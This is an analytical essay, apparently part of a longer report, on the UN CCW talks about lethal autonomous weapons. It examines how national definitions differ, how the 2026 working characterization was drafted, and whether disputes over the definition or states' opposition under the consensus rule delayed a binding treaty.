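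Weapons are also easier to inspect than software. An inspector can weigh a submunition or dig up a mine, and seismologists can often detect an explosion from another continent. But copying a program leaves the original in place, and an update can change what a machine does without changing how it looks. The five conditions for cluster munitions worked partly because a manufacturer would have to build a different weapon to get around them. The general purpose criterion probably transfers better to software because it never depended on an object's appearance, but enforcing it would still require evidence of what the software's owner intended.

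States' interests and the means of enforcement often explain a treaty's outcome at least as well as its wording does. Many members of the Mine Ban Treaty had little military need for mines when they joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026, although the definition they had accepted had not changed since 1997. They left because they wanted the option of mining their borders after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

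## Did the missing definition of autonomous weapons hold up a treaty?

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW is a treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate for the talks to 2013. In 2017 the members replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which adopts its reports by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

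For most of that time the group had no agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Critics suspected some states of prolonging the search for one to avoid discussing limits. The group agreed on a description on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its report. Eleven weeks later, the CCW's members had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. If the missing definition had been the main obstacle, that decision should have been fairly easy.

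### American, British and Chinese definitions

The EU's AI Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Governments discussing weapons have mostly looked for a threshold at which a weapon counts as autonomous, and they have set it at very different levels.

American military policy sets a low threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. Since 2012 the definition has covered weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Lethal autonomous weapon*. A weapon is merely "semi-autonomous" if it engages individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but most new ones need approval from senior officials.

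British military doctrine from 2011 set a much higher threshold, counting a system as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's broader intent and choose its own course of action from several alternatives. China proposed an even more demanding test in 2018. The weapon had to be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations.

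Real weapons show the effect of these definitions most clearly. A loitering munition such as Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. The Phalanx, a gun on many warships, can track and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because its crew might not have time to approve each shot. If jamming cuts a small attack drone's radio link just after its operator has picked out a vehicle, the drone may use image recognition to follow and hit the vehicle.

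| Weapon | US policy | British doctrine from 2011 | Chinese proposal of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, because it attacks only radars and does not learn |
| Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, because the crew can switch it off |
| Drone that finishes its attack after losing contact | Semi-autonomous, if the operator chose the target | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, because a person chose the target |

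The British and Chinese definitions leave out all three weapons, although armed forces have used the first two for decades. Britain could therefore say it had no autonomous weapons while Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx guns. In 2018 China announced that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under China's own definition, the ban would have restricted it very little. Few commanders want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of the target, and a manufacturer could exempt a weapon by adding an off switch.

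A government can have honest reasons for choosing a demanding definition. It reserves the word "autonomous" for machines that do something new, and it keeps a discussion about future weapons from becoming a dispute about old ones. But almost no weapons meet it, so a government can support strict rules for autonomous weapons without changing anything. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British definition was out of step with those of most other governments. By 2023 Britain had no official definition, and argued that a narrow one could soon become outdated and hinder the international talks. China also changed its position. In 2022 it proposed to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which implied a much broader category than its 2018 test.

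The American threshold is close to the one that supporters of a treaty use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in a position paper as those that, once activated, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC wants binding rules on these weapons and the United States does not, even though they define the weapons in almost the same words.

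### The rolling text

In 2023 the CCW's members changed the group's task to formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text", a draft he revised as discussions went on. By November 2024 the group had provisionally agreed on much of a description of autonomous weapons as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target.

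The words "and/or" soon disappeared. The definition in the 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers only systems that "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by a human operator. Suppose a system finds tanks by itself and marks them on a screen, a soldier picks one, and the system then attacks it. The earlier wording arguably covered this system, because it identifies and engages the target on its own, but the later wording does not, because a person selects the target. The change narrowed the definition, though it still covers the systems that worry people most.

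#### "Lethal"

The group's mandate included the word "lethal", but its members disagreed about whether a weapon had to kill to be covered. The 2025 text had no such condition in its opening sentence, and under that text a system used only to injure people or damage objects could still be covered.

On 31 August 2026, the first day of the group's final session, several governments tried to add a reference to lethality to the description. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that morning's debate, Russia argued that without a reference to death the description would cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure, which went beyond the group's mandate. The United States and India suggested adding "with lethal force". China wanted the text to specify that the weapons were designed to kill people.

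France answered that the laws of war contain no definition of lethality. *Box I* (2025), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, had already called lethality an effect rather than a characteristic of a weapon. This is a strong objection if lethality is judged separately for each use. A munition that destroys a radar might kill the radar's crew or nobody, so a commander would not know until afterwards whether it had counted as a lethal autonomous weapon.

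According to the United Nations transcript, New Zealand proposed a solution that afternoon. It said that if the group put lethality in the opening sentence, the group should state that the word referred to what the weapon could do. The final text and the chair's explanation of it followed this suggestion almost exactly.

#### "Integrated"

The word "integrated" was meant to settle which pieces of equipment belong to a weapon system. A modern weapon may depend on a radar in one place, a computer in another and a launcher in a third. Russia wanted the description to cover these distributed systems as well as single devices. The United States objected to the later phrase "functionally integrated", saying the description should depend on whether the system as a whole identified the target. India worried about civilian research, since many of the components also have peaceful uses.

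Not all of these objections would have narrowed the text. Russia asked for wider coverage on this point and, the same morning, for narrower coverage on lethality. A request for different wording is therefore weak evidence that a government wants to delay.

#### "Identify, select and engage"

The hardest question was how precisely a person must choose the target before the machine no longer counts as selecting it. Under the draft, a system stays in the category even if people determine a set of potential targets or their characteristics in advance. But it falls outside when those planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The chair proposed adding "specific" before "group" as well.

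Pakistan pointed out that armed forces usually define groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" counted as a specific group, the description's second sentence would cancel its first, and the description would cover very little. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" instead, so that a person would have to pick out each tank. Russia refused that wording but accepted the chair's.

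Brazil was concerned about the time between launch and attack. The group had written the second sentence to exclude "fire-and-forget" missiles, which hit a chosen target shortly after launch. But a loitering munition might search for its chosen target for hours or days, while civilians moved into the area. Brazil wanted to exclude a system only if its operators also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland, Switzerland and Panama supported the idea, and Germany was sympathetic.

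South Africa proposed that the definition require a system to "positively identify" its targets, to add certainty and help with accountability. This requirement would make sense in a rule about how weapons must perform, but it could have the opposite effect in a definition. A weapon that often mistook buses for tanks might not meet the definition, and the rules would then not apply to it.

### What paragraph 25 covers

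The paragraph was still unsettled on 3 September, the day before the report was due. The chair asked delegates not to discuss it yet because the wording might change again, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The version that the group adopted has four main parts:

- the system is a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together";
- it "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target";
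- it can do so "in a way that results in loss of life";
- it needs no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

Three subparagraphs qualify this. The first contains the two sentences about who determines the targets. The second keeps a system in the category even if a particular use kills nobody. The third lets the group change the description later, including by adding or removing types of weapon.

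Before the group adopted the text without a vote, the chair put several understandings on the record, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. He called paragraph 25 a "working characterization". He said the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on design and had not adopted them. Judging systems by capability closed a loophole in China's wording, which would have let a manufacturer describe a weapon as designed to destroy vehicles and ignore the people inside.

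The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system is still covered. This gave Pakistan and the ICRC much of what they wanted, but in a spoken explanation rather than in the paragraph itself.

Paragraph 25 gives results close to those of the American policy when applied to the same three weapons. The paragraph covers a loitering munition that searches for any radar, because people chose the category of target and the machine chose the specific radar. It probably also covers a missile-defence gun, since the gun can usually fire at crewed aircraft as well as missiles. A test based on design would have excluded the gun, because its designers meant it to stop missiles.

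The drone that loses contact is outside the category if its operator had already chosen the vehicle. If it loses sight of that vehicle and picks another of the same type, it has selected the target itself and is inside the category. The same drone with the same software can therefore be covered on one mission and not on the next. The opening sentence depends on what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on what its users did before the attack, which an inspector could not discover by examining the drone. The armed forces would have to keep records, much like the employers who judge for themselves whether New York's hiring law covers them.

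The chair's explanation does not limit how long a weapon may search for a target that a person has chosen. Brazil's munition, which is still looking for one particular vehicle two days after launch, could therefore be excluded even though its operators no longer know what surrounds the vehicle.

### Who accepted it, and on what terms

Turkey, a major producer of armed drones, joined the consensus but asked the chair to record a long list of conditions. It understood paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to later change. It said that the report created no new legal obligations and that the word "must" in it referred only to obligations each state already had. In Turkey's reading, references to human control did not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also said that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor form the basis for one.

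One of Turkey's conditions concerned drones that lose contact. Turkey understood the report to permit autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. Earlier in the week, it had argued that weapons needed some autonomy to complete their missions when an enemy jammed their communications. Turkey did not ask the group to remove such drones from paragraph 25, so its argument was about the rules for autonomous weapons.

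In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari criticises the new wording, which replaces "functionally integrated" with "operating together". He argues that under the old phrase, a component was part of the system only if the weapon needed it. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this because equipment can operate together in much looser combinations.

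Sari gives the example of a network in which many sensors, computers and weapons share data. One sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so people may not be able to say in advance which pieces make up the autonomous weapon. The test is capability, so a sensor might count merely because it could contribute. Governments might then have to review the sensor's legality, as a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari does not think such broad coverage is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the group intended it.

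A government could reply that the description imposes no duties related to sensors, so it doesn't need to define exactly what it covers yet. That reply works for a report, but it would be much weaker for a treaty that required states to test, limit or destroy every system it covered.

The ICRC had defended the July draft of paragraph 25 in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as a "workable and principled definition" that states must not narrow. That endorsement came before the group added "loss of life" and replaced "functionally integrated", so it may not apply to the final wording. The ICRC's main complaints were about missing rules. The draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that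 may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but the soldiers may have left by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

Some campaigners and governments wanted to start negotiating before the definition was settled. Stop Killer Robots argued in 2025 that the description was good enough for the group's purposes, and that states should leave further work on a definition to the negotiation of a legal instrument. Ireland called it futile to seek a watertight description before negotiations. Pakistan made the fullest argument, saying that the description didn't prohibit or permit anything, because the legal consequences were in other paragraphs, and that governments would refine the description through negotiation and practice.

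The report follows a "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. A missile-defence gun can therefore fit the description and still be legal. This helps to explain why military powers could accept such a broad description. Governments have less reason to fight over a definition that only sets the scope of their talks than over one where everything it covers is banned.

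### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a treaty was broad before the CCW's members met in November. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). On 23 October 2026, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on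 autonomous weapons*).

Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the conference's agenda on the first day and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. On Friday evening, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

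Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the supporters of a treaty gave way during the last two days:

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
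| Friday night | An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold is a critic of the outcome, but the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the last change. He told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The group of experts now has until 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal force is undecided. Campaigners called the outcome watered down, while Switzerland's foreign ministry called it a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal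 consensus* (2026).

Both are partly right. The old mandate was for elements of an instrument, and the new one is for the instrument itself. But one government can still block the instrument or keep it from being binding.

### The definition, the consensus rule or the opponents?

The strongest evidence that the missing definition caused delay is the time governments devoted to it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, says progress has been limited for more than a decade because states were divided over definitions, the kind of regulation they wanted and how to pursue it. A government that understood autonomy as the British did in 2011 could hardly agree on rules with one that had missile-defence guns in mind.

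But the group provisionally agreed on most of a description in November 2024, within months of the chair's first draft. Before the 2023 mandate, it had no instruction to formulate the elements of an instrument, so it had less need to settle what the instrument would cover. So the missing definition may have been partly a result of the slow talks as well as a cause. The governments that banned cluster munitions also began without a definition, but they agreed on one in 15 months because they had already decided to have a treaty.

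The changes made in the last week support the same conclusion. Paragraph 25 stayed broad, but the chair deleted a paragraph on states' duties because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he thought "should" would weaken existing law. Austria regretted the loss of this paragraph, which dealt with the manufacture of weapons, among other things. At a later meeting, covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. In Løvold's account of the November conference, governments argued about the words "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions", none of which comes from paragraph 25.

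The consensus rule explains how a small minority could prevail. An illustration with made-up odds shows how demanding the rule is. If each of 128 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it is:

0.99^128 ≈ 0.28

If each state had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of consensus would be about one in 700. Consensus is easier to reach than this suggests, because real governments do not decide independently, and many let a text pass rather than stand alone against it. The CCW's members have adopted protocols by consensus, including the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, and they agreed paragraph 25 in the same way. The consensus rule gave opponents of a treaty a veto, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to use it.

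At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, because existing law already applied and autonomous weapons could even reduce harm to civilians. Turkey had rejected a binding instrument on the day of the agreement. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Israel also resisted binding rules. Most of these countries have advanced arms industries or dangerous neighbours, and several have both.

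A better definition would not have removed the opposition or the consensus rule, which together are enough to explain the result in November 2026. Without the rule, about 98 states could have started negotiating a treaty, though the main military powers might have ignored it. The rule would not have stopped them if no state had been opposed.

This record gives only limited support to the claim that states use definitions to delay. The United States and Russia behaved unlike typical stallers in some ways, since both proposed specific wording and accepted a working definition. They kept up their opposition after the definition was agreed, as one would expect if their doubts about it had been a pretext, but they had never said that a definition was all they were waiting for. In November the delay came from a blocked agenda and from a Russian delegation that reportedly said it had no instructions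 to accept negotiations of any kind. The evidence is thinner for the years before 2024, when an unsettled definition could have suited governments that preferred not to state their opposition so openly.

### Agreement that cost nothing

Governments may also have accepted paragraph 25 because it did not bind them. Everybody could sign a description that created no duties, came with spoken understandings and allowed later changes. Turkey said almost as much. On this view, the group postponed the problem of definition, and the constructive ambiguity in "operating together" will lead to a dispute as soon as something depends on it.

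The two explanations lead to different expectations for the next two years. If the definition is no longer an obstacle, delegates should be able to leave paragraph 25 mostly alone while they argue about prohibitions. If they agreed only because the definition committed them to nothing, the old disputes will return whenever a draft attaches a serious duty to the category. Suppose a draft required a person to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon. A navy could not accept this for its missile-defence guns, which have to fire within seconds. Its government could ask for an exception to that duty, which other states could examine on its merits. Or it could ask for a narrower definition, which would also exempt the guns from every other duty and might exempt the loitering munitions too.
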